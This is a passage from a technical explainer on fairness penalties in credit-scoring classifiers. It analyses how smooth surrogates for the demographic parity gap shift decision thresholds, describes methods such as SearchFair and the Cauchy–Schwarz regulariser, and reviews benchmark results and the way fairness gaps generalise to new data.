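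The clearest statutory text is a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which prohibits employers from using "different cutoff scores" for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues read the ban as applying even when the purpose is affirmative action. A group-aware hiring rule based on race or sex has different cut-offs by construction. The quoted prohibition does not mention the use of protected attributes in training, so the legal status of group-blind rules is open to argument. Lohaus and colleagues wrote in 2022 that EU law leaves more room for measures that correct indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart to disparate impact.

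## What a model learns from a differentiable version of the penalty

Developers usually train on smooth surrogates for the error count and the parity gap, and the choice of surrogate affects which decisions a model learns at a given λ.

### Why gradient descent cannot use counts

A logistic regression or a neural network gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's weights would change the objective, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the objective.

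Suppose an applicant scores 0.470 and the cut-off is 0.5. A small change in the weights might raise the score to 0.471, but the lender would still refuse the applicant, so neither the error count nor the parity gap would change. Both have a gradient of zero almost everywhere and no gradient where a decision flips, so gradient descent would leave the weights at their starting values.

The usual surrogates for the error count are squared loss and log loss. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability s, log loss is −ln s when the applicant repays and −ln(1 − s) when the applicant defaults. Developers can choose from more surrogates for the parity gap.

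The simplest differentiable version of the penalty uses the difference between the groups' mean scores. The score can be the probability s or its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which are zero at s = 1/2 and have no upper or lower limit. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) uses the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. For logistic regression, this distance is the log-odds up to a constant factor. With membership coded as 0 or 1, the covariance equals π_a × π_b times the difference between the groups' mean distances, so it is a rescaled difference in mean scores.

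Another option is to replace the decision's jump from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues for such curves because they are bounded. With an unbounded score, an applicant far from the cut-off can outweigh dozens of applicants near it, even though each applicant receives only one decision.

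A fourth approach compares the groups' whole score distributions. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, start from the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap in approval rates that any cut-off could produce. Training on small random batches of data causes a problem, because the absolute value of a noisy difference overestimates the true gap on average. If both groups have an approval rate of 50% and each batch contains 16 people from each group, the batches will show an average gap of about 14 percentage points where none exists. Rychener and colleagues therefore recommend the squared L² distance and the squared maximum mean discrepancy, and prove that both allow corrections that remove this bias from the gradient.

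### How far each version moves the threshold

Suppose the model can use group membership and give each applicant any score, and that group a still has the higher mean score. The penalty then adds (w/π_a) × score to the objective for each member of group a and subtracts (w/π_b) × score for each member of group b. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to an applicant's score to zero gives the best score for that applicant.

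With squared loss, a score of s for someone in group a with repayment probability η has an expected loss of (s − η)² plus a constant. The condition is

2(s − η) + w/π_a = 0, so s = η − w/(2π_a).

The score exceeds 1/2 when η > 1/2 + w/(2π_a). This is the same threshold as for 0–1 loss with decision rates.

With log loss and a penalty on mean probabilities, the condition is

(s − η)/(s(1 − s)) + w/π_a = 0.

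At the cut-off, s(1 − s) is 1/4, so the threshold is 1/2 + w/(4π_a). If the penalty applies to mean log-odds instead, the condition is s − η + w/π_a = 0, because the derivative of log loss with respect to the log-odds is s − η. The threshold is then 1/2 + w/π_a.

All these results follow one formula. In group a, the threshold moves up by w/(2π_a) times the slope of the penalised quantity divided by the slope of the loss, both measured at the cut-off. In group b, it moves down by the same expression with π_b in place of π_a.

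The table shows this for the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, where the groups are the same size and the Bayes rule has a gap of 25 points.

| Loss | The penalty compares | Shift of group a's threshold | Thresholds at λ = 1/21 | Gap in approval rates at λ = 1/21 (points) | λ at which approval rates match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | decision rates | w/(2π_a) | 0.55 and 0.45 | 12.5 | 0.091 |
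| Squared | mean scores | w/(2π_a) | 0.55 and 0.45 | 12.5 | 0.091 |
| Log | mean probabilities | w/(4π_a) | 0.525 and 0.475 | 18.75 | 0.167 |
| Log | mean log-odds | w/π_a | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.048 |

The same λ removes a quarter of the gap in the third row and all of it in the fourth, so values of λ from different implementations are not comparable, even when the papers describe the penalty in the same words. Even measuring log loss in bits instead of natural units reduces the shift by about 30%. Putting a weight of λ on the covariance is equivalent to putting a weight of λ/4 on the gap in mean scores if the groups are equally large, and 0.09λ if one group makes up a tenth of the population.

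Steeper smoothing does not solve this. With log loss, a steep S-curve produces a much larger shift than the one in the first row, even though it is nearly a count. The model can avoid the penalty on an approval by giving the applicant a score just below 1/2. For someone in group a with η above 1/2, this raises the expected log loss by about 2(η − 1/2)², which is tiny when η is close to 1/2. The threshold therefore moves by about √(w/(2π_a)), and in the example a λ of only 0.01 equalises the approval rates.

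It makes sense to compare penalties at settings that leave the same gap, rather than at the same λ. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to choosing the weight in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*. At each weight, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the groups' prediction distributions are, and they let the user choose a weight based on the results.

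### Equal mean scores do not imply equal decisions

Suppose half of group a scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while everyone in group b scores 0.6. Both groups have a mean of 0.6, so a penalty on the difference in mean scores is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 50% of group a and 100% of group b.

A penalty on mean log-odds would make this worse. The mean log-odds are 0.67 in group a and 0.41 in group b, so the penalty would push group a's scores down, although group a already has the lower approval rate.

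A penalty on mean probabilities can also have no effect when it should have one. In an earlier example, two groups had the same average probability but different spreads, and the Bayes rule approved 37.5% of one and nobody in the other. Because the averages match, a model trained with squared loss or log loss plus this penalty will output the true probabilities at every λ below 1, and the gap in approval rates will not shrink.

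The penalty can even create a gap in approval rates. Suppose half of group a has a repayment probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.55, while everyone in an equally large group b has 0.55. The Bayes rule approves everyone. But the mean scores differ by 0.2, so with squared loss the penalty raises group a's threshold. Once w exceeds 0.05, the lender refuses half of group a and nobody in group b. The exact parity penalty could not cause this, because Bayes decisions with no gap always remain optimal under it.

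In the example with evenly spread probabilities, the mismatch is milder. With log loss and mean probabilities, the approval rates match at λ = 1/6. The mean scores still differ, because this penalty moves scores near 1/2 further than scores near 0 or 1. A developer who keeps raising λ until the mean scores match, at about λ = 0.21, gets thresholds of 0.63 and 0.37. Group b then has the higher approval rate, 54% against 46%.

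Yao and colleagues call the difference between the true parity gap and its smooth surrogate the *surrogate-fairness gap*. Training reduces only the surrogate, so nothing keeps this difference small. They find that this gap tends to be larger for unbounded surrogates.

### Matching whole distributions

If the two groups have identical score distributions, their approval rates match at every cut-off. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, prove that a group-aware rule can meet this requirement without losing more accuracy than it would by equalising approval rates at one cut-off, provided that probabilities vary smoothly within each group. They take the scores with the lowest squared loss among all those that have the same distribution in every group. Approving everyone whose score is at least 1/2 then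 gives the most accurate decisions that satisfy parity.

In the running example, the best fair scores subtract 0.1 from each probability in group a and add 0.1 in group b, so the scores in both groups range from 0.1 to 0.9. A cut-off of 1/2 on these scores is the same as thresholds on the original probabilities of 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b. The lender could later change the cut-off and still approve both groups at equal rates. However, the theorem concerns exact parity, and a penalty with a modest weight may leave the model well short of it.

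Penalties on distributions differ mainly in how they measure distance. A recent one comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. If p and q here stand for the densities of the two groups' predictions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is

D = −ln[(∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²)].

The divergence is zero when the densities are identical and grows without limit as their overlap shrinks to zero. To estimate it, Liu and colleagues use a kernel, a function that gives each pair of predictions a similarity between 0 and 1. The estimate is the log of the average similarity within group a, plus the log of the average similarity within group b, minus twice the log of the average similarity between the groups. They multiply this estimate by a coefficient and add it to the log loss and an ordinary penalty on large model weights.

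This penalty detects the difference between a group split between scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and a group where everyone scores 0.6. The strength of the effect depends on the kernel's width, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a Gaussian kernel, the divergence is about 8.3 at a width of 0.1 and about 0.06 at a width of 0.5. Changing the width can therefore change the size of the penalty a hundredfold while λ stays the same.

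Liu and colleagues argue for their divergence partly because, for normal distributions, it is never larger than the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they call it a tighter bound for this reason. This is weak support on its own, since half the Kullback–Leibler divergence would also be smaller without controlling the gap any better. The case for the new penalty has to rest on its performance in experiments.

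Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, which is zero only when predictions and group membership are independent. An ordinary correlation can be zero even when the two are related nonlinearly. Their penalty also works for continuous attributes such as age, and for several attributes at once.

Like the squared parity gap, a smooth distance rarely brings exact parity at any finite weight, because its slope is zero at parity. Generali Lince and colleagues give an exact expression for the effect of one such penalty, the squared Wasserstein distance. For each pair of people that their method matches, the penalty divides the difference between the two original predictions by 1 plus a multiple of the penalty weight, so the difference approaches zero only as the weight grows without bound.

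### When a surrogate gives the exact rule

A surrogate can change the scores and still lead to the right decisions. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives conditions under which it does so for the exact group-blind rule. The objective is the average of

L(outcome, f) − λ × M(group, f),

where f is an applicant's score, the lender approves if f > 0, and M is the surrogate for the fairness term. This λ multiplies only the fairness term and can exceed 1.

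Let L₁′ and L₀′ be the slopes of L at f = 0 for someone who repays and someone who defaults, and let M_a′ and M_b′ be the slopes of M for members of the two groups. As before, c is the cost of a default. If the losses are convex and each applicant's expected objective is strictly convex with a finite minimum, the surrogate gives the exact rule when these three conditions hold:

1. L₁′ < L₀′
2. L₁′ − L₀′ = M_a′ − M_b′
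3. c × L₁′ + (1 − c) × L₀′ = λ × [π_a × M_a′ + (1 − π_a) × M_b′]

The first condition means that raising a score slightly above zero must do more for accuracy if the applicant will repay than if the applicant will default. The second requires the two surrogates to be equally steep at the cut-off, and it has no counterpart in ordinary classification. The third fixes the cut-off by requiring a score of zero for an applicant with η = c who is exactly as likely as a random person to belong to group a. The conditions are also necessary if they must work for a range of applicants around that point.

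The second condition matters less in practice than it may seem. If it alone fails, and its two sides still have the same sign, the model follows a rule of the correct form, but with λ multiplied by the ratio of the two sides. The shifts in the table differ for the same reason. A developer who sets λ from the resulting gap will correct for the ratio without knowing it.

Logistic loss with a linear penalty satisfies all three conditions when c = 1/2. The penalty is λ times the covariance between group membership and the score, as in Zafar and colleagues' method but without the absolute value. For an applicant with features x, the expected objective is

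ln(1 + e^f) − S × f, where S = η(x) − λ(q(x) − π_a).

Its minimum is where the sigmoid of f equals S. The model therefore outputs

η(x) − λ(q(x) − π_a)

in the place where an ordinary logistic regression outputs a probability. Approving when this number exceeds 1/2 is the exact group-blind rule, with λ equal to τ/(2π_a × π_b).

When λ = 0.2, the outputs for Maria and Julia from the earlier example are 0.47 and 0.51. These give the decisions that the penalised rule requires, but a lender who also used the outputs to set interest rates would offer Julia better terms, even though Maria is more likely to repay.

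The same paper bounds the effect of imperfect training. For this pair of losses, a model's exact penalised objective is above its best value by at most the square root of half the amount by which the surrogate objective is above its own best value. A model within 0.0002 of the best surrogate value is therefore within 0.01 of the best exact value.

### The largest usable λ

The sigmoid always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but η(x) − λ(q(x) − π_a) can leave that range if λ is large. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to group a, and π_a = 0.5. The expression is zero at λ = 0.25 and negative at any larger λ. Once it is negative, the applicant's expected objective falls without limit as the score goes to minus infinity, so no best model exists.

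The largest usable λ is therefore the smaller of two numbers:

- the lowest value of η/(q − π_a) among applicants with q > π_a;
- the lowest value of (1 − η)/(π_a − q) among applicants with q < π_a.

The limit depends on the most extreme applicants in the population, so no single value is safe for all datasets. If some people who probably belong to group a are almost certain to default, the limit is close to zero.

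*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* tests this in a simulation where half the people have positive outcomes. Each person has two features, which follow a different normal distribution for each outcome. The features also determine the person's probability of belonging to each group. The simulation keeps both features between −6 and 6 because the largest usable λ would otherwise be zero. With these limits, it is 1.18.

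The researchers trained a model on 20,000 simulated people, repeated this 20 times, and measured how far its decisions fell short of the exact rule. The shortfall stayed small for λ below 1.18 and rose steeply above that. The model received the true values of η and q as inputs, so the simulation separates the effect of the loss from the difficulty of estimating probabilities. An experiment on credit records, using hinge loss and a penalty on differences in true positive rates, showed a similar reversal. The gap shrank almost to zero near λ = 1, then grew to 49 points at λ = 2.

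The limit exists because the penalty is linear and signed. The penalty keeps falling as group b's mean score rises further above group a's. If the developer penalises the absolute value of the difference instead, neither the loss nor the penalty can be negative, so the objective cannot fall below zero. Once the mean scores match, moving them apart in either direction increases the penalty.

The absolute value stops the runaway, but extreme scores can still lower the loss. Suppose that in the example with evenly spread probabilities, 1% of group a has only a 1% chance of repaying, and the developer uses log loss and penalises the absolute gap in mean log-odds. For any w above about 0.005, the model closes that gap with the least increase in log loss by giving these few applicants, whom the lender would have refused anyway, log-odds of about −107, which lowers the mean for the whole group.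 For everyone else the thresholds move only to 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap in approval rates is still 22 points, compared with 24 under the Bayes rule. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the penalty is already zero.

### Models that satisfy the relaxed requirement but not parity

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found the same kind of failure in trained models. They studied methods that limit a surrogate of the parity gap, and showed that a model can meet the limit perfectly while its decisions remain very unequal.

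One reason is that a gap in mean scores does not depend on the model's intercept, the constant it adds to every score. In the earlier example, one group had scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and the other had 0.6. Lowering every score by 0.2 leaves the means equal but changes the approval rates from 50% and 100% to 50% and 0%. The intercept has a large effect on who gets a loan, but the surrogate provides no information about how to set it.

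Lohaus and colleagues also examined a method that formally guarantees a limit on the true gap by bounding it from above and below with convex functions. On their small synthetic dataset, no model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was above 1.13. A gap can never exceed 1, so the method guaranteed nothing on this dataset.

The researchers also trained classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult income data, varying both the limit on the mean-score surrogate and the strength of ordinary regularisation, which discourages complicated models. Tightening the fairness limit narrowed the true gap when regularisation was strong but had no effect when it was weak. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the surrogate by changing the scores of a few selected people, as in the example with log-odds of −107. Regularisation penalises such extreme scores. A developer who tests a penalty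 on a simple model may therefore be misled about its effect in a large neural network.

Their remedy, SearchFair, does not ask the surrogate to measure the gap accurately. It works as follows:

1. Add a signed convex surrogate to the loss, together with a squared penalty on the model's weights.
2. Train the model at λ = 0, where decisions favour one group, and at a larger λ, usually 1, where they favour the other.
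3. Train again at the midpoint and measure the actual gap in approval rates.
4. Keep the half of the range in which the gap changes sign, and repeat.

Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere between the two starting values. The squared penalty on the weights matters here because it grows faster than a linear reward for extreme scores and gives the objective a single minimum. The signed surrogate can be inaccurate, because it only has to move the decisions from favouring one group to favouring the other. The search then finds the λ that closes the true gap.

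"Too Relaxed to Be Fair" compares SearchFair with three other fairness methods on six datasets, with the permitted gap set to zero throughout. SearchFair reliably brought the gap close to zero, and only a method that solves a harder, non-convex problem matched it. The two methods based on mean scores did reasonably well on some datasets with a linear model but usually left larger gaps with a more flexible one. On Adult, however, every method that reached parity gave nearly everyone the same decision, so the model may not be useful at the λ SearchFair finds to close the gap.

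## What happened when models were trained with the penalty

Finocchiaro trained linear classifiers with log loss, with and without the parity penalty, to see whether their decisions followed the theory. Each experiment consisted of 30 training runs. Finocchiaro also tried penalties on false positive rates, on false negative rates, and on "expected equality of opportunity", which compares how often people with positive outcomes receive positive decisions.

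### Two groups of identical people

In the first experiment, the two groups were the same size, and everyone in a group had the same probability of a positive outcome, p_a or p_b. The features were these probabilities and three random numbers. Finocchiaro set p_a to 0.3 and λ to 0.15, then varied p_b from 0 to 1.

Since the members of each group are identical, the two-person formula applies to the groups as a whole. At λ = 0.15, w is about 0.18, so different treatment is optimal only if one probability is at least 0.68 and the other is at most 0.32. This gives three ranges:

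- if p_b is below 0.50, both rules refuse everyone;
- if p_b is between 0.50 and 0.68, the Bayes rule approves group b and the penalised rule refuses everyone;
- if p_b is above 0.68, both rules approve group b and refuse group a.

The penalised and unpenalised models had significantly different parity gaps only when p_b was at least 0.50, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test of the theory, because below 0.50 there is no gap to penalise. The upper end of the range of p_b where the models differ would be more informative, but Finocchiaro doesn't report it for the trained models. The caption to a diagram of the optimal decisions gives it as 0.75, but no λ produces that value when p_a = 0.3. The upper end rises with λ until it reaches 0.70 at λ = 1/6, and for larger λ the penalised rule never treats the groups differently.

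Finocchiaro doesn't specify which smooth version of the gap the models used, and the upper end also depends on that choice. With log loss, a penalty on mean probabilities would put the upper end at about 0.59. A penalty on mean log-odds would give the groups the same decision at every p_b.

The other penalties had less effect. The false positive penalty made a difference when p_b was between 0.50 and 0.65, and the false negative penalty made no significant difference.

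### Lending and heart disease

Finocchiaro then kept the data fixed and varied λ. The German lending dataset covers 1,000 applicants, of whom 19.1% are under 25. The outcome was positive for 57.8% of these younger applicants and 72.8% of the others. The penalty had little effect at any λ, and the penalised models did not differ significantly from the unpenalised ones on any of the fairness measures.

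Finocchiaro explains this partly by looking at the "average member" of each group. The averages, 0.728 and 0.578, are both above 1/2, so both the Bayes rule and the penalised rule would approve the average member of each group.

However, a group's average repayment probability does not determine its approval rate. Suppose repayment probabilities were uniformly distributed between 0.456 and 1 among the older applicants and between 0.156 and 1 among the younger ones. The averages would be the same as in the data, but the Bayes rule would approve 92% of the older applicants and 59% of the younger ones. A group-aware lender with an exact parity penalty would then close the gap at a λ of about 0.07, and at every λ it would approve applicants with their group's average repayment probability.

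*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) trained neural networks on this dataset without a penalty, using almost the same age split, and also found a gap, which averaged 12.2 percentage points. Comparing the average members of each group therefore doesn't reliably show whether the unpenalised decisions are already equal.

The size of the dataset may be a better explanation. The gap that Han and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of 6 points across ten runs with different data splits and random seeds. If a lender holds out a fifth of the applicants for testing, only about 38 of those held out will be under 25. With an approval rate near 80%, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, enough to hide a substantial effect. Alternatively, the linear models may have approved nearly everyone, since 70% of all applicants had a positive outcome.

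In the heart disease data, the groups are the two sexes, with positive rates of 0.75 and 0.449. The group with the lower rate makes up 63% of the data. Because the rates fall on opposite sides of 1/2, the Bayes rule would give the average members of the two groups different decisions. According to the two-person formula, the penalised rule should give both a positive decision once λ exceeds about 0.05.

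In the experiment, accuracy tended to fall only when λ was above 0.3. The penalised models had somewhat smaller differences in positive-decision rates and false positive rates. False negative rates did not change significantly, and the difference in expected equality of opportunity increased. Finocchiaro suspects that numerical instability caused this increase, because the difference was very small to begin with.

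Several factors contribute to the difference between 0.05 and 0.3. Allowing for the unequal group sizes raises the λ at which the change is predicted only to 0.06. If the models used log loss with a penalty on mean probabilities, the predicted value would be about 0.11. The remaining difference probably has more to do with variation within the groups, because changing the first decisions, those near 1/2, barely reduces accuracy.

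This still doesn't explain why accuracy fell when λ rose above 0.3. The smaller group makes up 37% of the data, so the exact group-aware rule would close the gap by λ = 0.27 at the latest and then stop changing. A group-blind model, or one trained with a smooth penalty, could keep changing beyond that point. The training procedure may also have contributed. The ordinary loss is weighted by 1 − λ, so a model trained at λ = 0.9 with a fixed learning rate and number of passes through the data gets only a tenth of the usual push towards accurate predictions at each step.

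These experiments support the general claim that a penalty's effect depends on the data. But they are too small, and the smooth penalty is described too vaguely, to confirm the formulas for particular values of λ.

### Larger comparisons

Han and colleagues built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) because earlier papers had prepared the same data in different ways. Reported accuracy on the Adult income data varied by as much as 17 percentage points between papers, far more than a fairness penalty usually lowers it. FFB applies the same preparation and training procedure to every method. Its results come from 45,079 training runs on tables of personal data, photographs and online comments.

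Without any penalty, the gaps vary widely:

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | gender | 78.2% | 52.4 ± 1.3 |
| Adult, high income | gender | 85.4% | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | gender | 67.1% | 13.4 ± 2.5 |
| German lending | age | 75.2% | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| US Census, high income | gender | 82.3% | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
| US Census, employment | gender | 81.6% | 0.6 ± 0.2 |

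The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten runs. Han and colleagues advise against testing fairness methods on the German data, where the gap is too unstable, or on the employment data, where the gap is already very small. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) chooses its test data more carefully. Before running any fairness method, it applies fixed rules to 105 candidate tasks and keeps the 21 with a measurable disparity and a real conflict between accuracy and fairness. But these tasks involve predicting numbers, so the benchmark doesn't replace FFB for yes-or-no decisions.

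In FFB, a larger penalty weight usually produced a smaller gap and lower accuracy, as the theory predicts. The main exception was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to infer a person's group from the first network's output. There, the weight and the gap had no consistent relationship. On the online comments, changing the penalty weights had no visible effect on the parity gap, although it affected the ratio of the two groups' positive rates.

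The weights also had very different scales. Han and colleagues tried 14 values from 0.2 to 4 for a smooth version of the parity gap, and values from 50 to 1,000 for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses kernels to measure how strongly predictions depend on group membership. In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, log loss and a penalty on mean probabilities, a weight of 0.2 was already enough to equalise approval rates. But FFB's networks don't receive group membership as an input, and group-blind rules can need much larger weights.

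HSIC gave the best overall compromise between accuracy and fairness, particularly on tables of personal data, but did less well on photographs. Han and colleagues tested image networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million parameters and found no clear relationship between network size and either accuracy or fairness.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with four others on five datasets, using ten random splits of each. The table shows their results for gender on three of the datasets. Each cell lists the accuracy, then the parity gap in percentage points.

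| Penalty | Adult | COMPAS | US Census, high income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6%, 16.5 | 66.9%, 13.2 | 82.0%, 10.3 |
| Difference in mean predictions | 82.4%, 1.3 | 64.2%, 5.8 | 81.3%, 1.0 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.9%, 2.5 | 64.8%, 3.1 | 80.9%, 2.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9%, 2.7 | 63.2%, 1.8 | 81.4%, 1.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8%, 0.7 | 65.0%, 3.9 | 80.0%, 0.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3%, 2.4 | 64.3%, 1.3 | 81.9%, 0.8 |

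Every penalty removed most of the demographic parity gap. Accuracy fell by two to four points on Adult and by at most two on the census data. The simple penalty on mean predictions did about as well as the more elaborate ones on the two large datasets, but it left a much larger gap on COMPAS, which has only 6,172 people.

The table doesn't show which penalty is best, because each row uses a different weight and ends at a different gap. On Adult, the Cauchy–Schwarz model is 0.9 points more accurate than the model with the simple penalty, but its gap is 1.1 points larger. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the weights, and found that their penalty had the smallest gap at most levels of accuracy. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* also measures two areas for each method's whole set of results. The first is larger when the method reaches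 better combinations of accuracy and fairness. The second is larger when some of the method's weights produce poor combinations, which can happen even when the method does well on the first measure.

Raising the weight of the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty did not always improve fairness. On Adult, increasing the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but fairness was noticeably worse at 0.1. With the exact penalty, a larger weight never widens the optimal classifier's gap, so this reversal must come from the surrogate penalty or the training.

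On Adult, the simple penalty reduced the parity gap but more than doubled the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, from 8.4 to about 20 percentage points. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced that difference by 73%.

Some newer benchmarks address other forms of fairness. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, used US Census data to compare algorithms that limit differences in *loss* between groups. They note that there is no standard method for training neural networks under constraints, and that no algorithm is guaranteed to converge for the general problem. A developer cannot use their results to choose a demographic parity penalty, because two groups can have equal losses and very different approval rates.

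### When the gap reopens on new data

A developer wants equal rates among future applicants but can measure the penalty only on the training data. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this gap in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and measured its performance for men and women by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. One of their penalties compared the average predicted probabilities for men and women.

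| | AUC gap on training images | On validation images | On test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on average predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Both models looked almost perfectly fair on the training images, but on the test images the model trained with the penalty was less fair than the one trained without it. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A network with enough parameters can fit the training data so well that it makes almost no mistakes for either sex, which leaves almost no gap in performance for the penalty to reduce.

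These figures are weak evidence about demographic parity. The test set has only 234 images, so the rise from 0.047 to 0.076 could be noise. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 images, the two models differ by only 0.004. An AUC gap also differs from a gap in positive rates, and a model could close either one without closing the other.

Their face recognition experiment used a different method but gives a clearer example of overfitting. They changed the training so that the network had to separate women's faces more widely. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people outside it.

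If a network overfits until it reproduces every training label, a penalty on errors falls to zero, but a parity penalty stays active because the groups' positive rates still differ by as much as their labels do. The network may then close the gap by memorising exceptions. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people from each group, with positive labels for 625 in group a and 375 in group b. The network could learn to refuse 125 particular people in group a and approve 125 particular people in group b. Its gap on the training data would be zero, but it would treat new applicants as before, with a gap of about 25 points between the groups.

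To limit this, *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes applying the fairness requirement only to a network's last layer after ordinary training, which leaves far fewer parameters that could memorise exceptions. Cherepanova and colleagues had unsuccessfully tried applying penalties to held-out images while adjusting the whole network.

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied the difference between the groups' average outputs, which is much closer to the parity gap. They trained networks on COMPAS with gender as the protected attribute, once without a penalty and once with each of three fairness penalties. In every case, the difference was larger on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Compared with training without a penalty, some penalties slightly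 reduced the discrepancy between test and training data, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

They also derived an upper limit on the expected discrepancy. It depends on how much the trained model reveals about the features and group membership of the people in its training data, but not on their outcomes. If the groups contain n_a and n_b people, the limit is roughly proportional to

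1/(n_a + 2) + 1/(n_b + 2).

For 1,000 people, this expression is smallest when the two groups are the same size, and 2.7 times as large when one group has 900 people and the other has 100. A developer with plenty of data overall may therefore still be unable to trust the training gap, because one group is small.

Two papers from 2026 extend this theory. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* shows that a small parity gap in training carries over to the population as the dataset grows, if the information the model retains about its training data grows more slowly than the number of people and neither group's share shrinks to zero. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* derives limits on the gap in new data that hold with high probability. It also gives an algorithm that uses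 these limits in training, so the developer can control the gap among future applicants rather than only the gap measured among past ones.

All of these guarantees assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests fairness methods when the training data are artificial records that differ from real data. The program that generates the records adds noise to protect people's privacy. Methods that adjust a model's decisions after training remained reliable, while methods applied before or during training were less reliable.

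### The cost of estimating the thresholds

A gap can reopen even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's repayment probability but must set the two groups' thresholds from one sample of 1,000 people. It chooses thresholds that approve about half of each group and make the two rates equal in the sample. If each group has 500 people, the gap in the population will still be about 2.5 percentage points on average. With groups of 900 and 100, it will be about 4.2 points.

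In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) worked out how much of this problem is unavoidable. Any classifier trained on limited data has to estimate the repayment probabilities, and errors in those estimates lead to mistakes even without a fairness requirement. A lender that must also limit the gap has to estimate the best thresholds too, which depend on how the probabilities are distributed in each group. If the Bayes rule already meets the limit comfortably, both thresholds are 1/2 and the added difficulty disappears.

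Zeng and colleagues prove that any method must fall short of the best fair rule by at least a certain amount on at least one of the populations they consider. This minimum shortfall shrinks as the dataset grows, at a rate determined by the larger of the errors in estimating the probabilities and the thresholds. Fairness therefore slows learning only when the thresholds are harder to estimate than the probabilities. This slowdown is separate from the accuracy lost under the exact penalised rule, which remains however much data the lender collects.

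Their measure of the shortfall adds a term for unfairness to the difference in error rates, because a classifier that ignores the fairness limit can make fewer mistakes than the best fair one and would otherwise appear better. Their method, FairBayes-DDP+, matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. It refines their earlier post-processing method, with adjustments for cases where many people have exactly the same probability.

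They tested it on Adult, repeating the procedure 1,000 times for each limit on the gap:

| Limit on the gap (points) | Average gap achieved (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 79.1% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 79.4% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 80.5% |
| 14 | 13.5 | 80.8% |

The achieved gap had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The average gap was 0.8 points when the limit was zero, and slightly below the limit in the other cases. Tightening the limit from 14 points to 10 reduced accuracy by 0.3 points, and tightening it from 6 to 2 reduced accuracy by 0.6 points. Each further reduction in the gap lowered accuracy more than the one before, as the exact rule predicts.

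## Who receives a different decision

The penalised rule treats most people exactly as the Bayes rule does. If the lender can use group membership and both groups are large, a decision changes only for someone whose predicted probability lies between the old threshold of 1/2 and their group's new threshold. In group a, the people just above 1/2 lose their loans. In group b, the people just below 1/2 gain them. (A group-blind rule can also reorder people within a group, so its changes are less tidy.)

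### Counting gains and losses

Let f_a be the density of predicted probabilities in group a near 1/2, so that a narrow interval of width d contains a fraction f_a × d of the group. Group a's threshold rises by τ/(2π_a), so the fraction of the whole population that loses a loan is

π_a × f_a × τ/(2π_a) = f_a × τ/2.

The group share cancels out. A smaller group's threshold moves further, but fewer people are there for it to affect. By the same calculation, a fraction f_b × τ/2 of the population gains a loan. The ratio of losses to gains is therefore f_a/f_b, whatever the sizes of the groups. This is an approximation for small shifts, but it is exact if the density is constant between the old threshold and the new one, as it is in these four examples at parity:

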